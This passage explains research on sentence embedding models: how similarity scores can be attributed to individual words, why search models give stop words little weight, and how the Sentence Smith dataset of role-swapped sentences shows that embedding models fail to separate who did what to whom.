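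More recent work uses an approximate version that needs no extra training. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) tested it on sentences and their translations. Word links derived from the best models' scores reached an F1 of 0.64 against links drawn by people, compared with 0.25 for linking words at the same position. The scores therefore capture correspondences between words, even though the models were never trained on word-by-word translations.

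In a model trained for search, 97.6% of the scores for stop words (very common words such as "the", "by" and "not") lay within 0.05 of zero, while scores for other words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. English expresses much of its grammar through stop words. "The snake bites the tiger" and "the snake is bitten by the tiger" differ mainly in "is", "by" and the ending of the verb. It makes sense for a search model to give stop words little weight, since topic usually matters more in search than who did what. A stop word with a score near zero could still have some influence, if, for example, "by" changes the vector of "tiger" in a lower layer and the method attributes the change to "tiger".

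Editing the roles directly avoids this problem. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph and generates a new sentence from it. For example, it turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model should place the original closer to the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" than to the edited sentence, although the edited sentence shares more words with the original. The data contain about 2,000 such swaps, along with negations, antonyms and other edits. Two annotators agreed that the edits had changed the meaning in at least 98% of the cases they checked.

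The embedding models failed on role swaps, among other edits. A model that fails on role swaps may still represent the roles, because cosine similarity adds up agreement over all dimensions, and three shared words can outweigh a small difference that marks the biter. Training a classifier to identify the biter from the embedding alone would test whether the embedding contains that difference.
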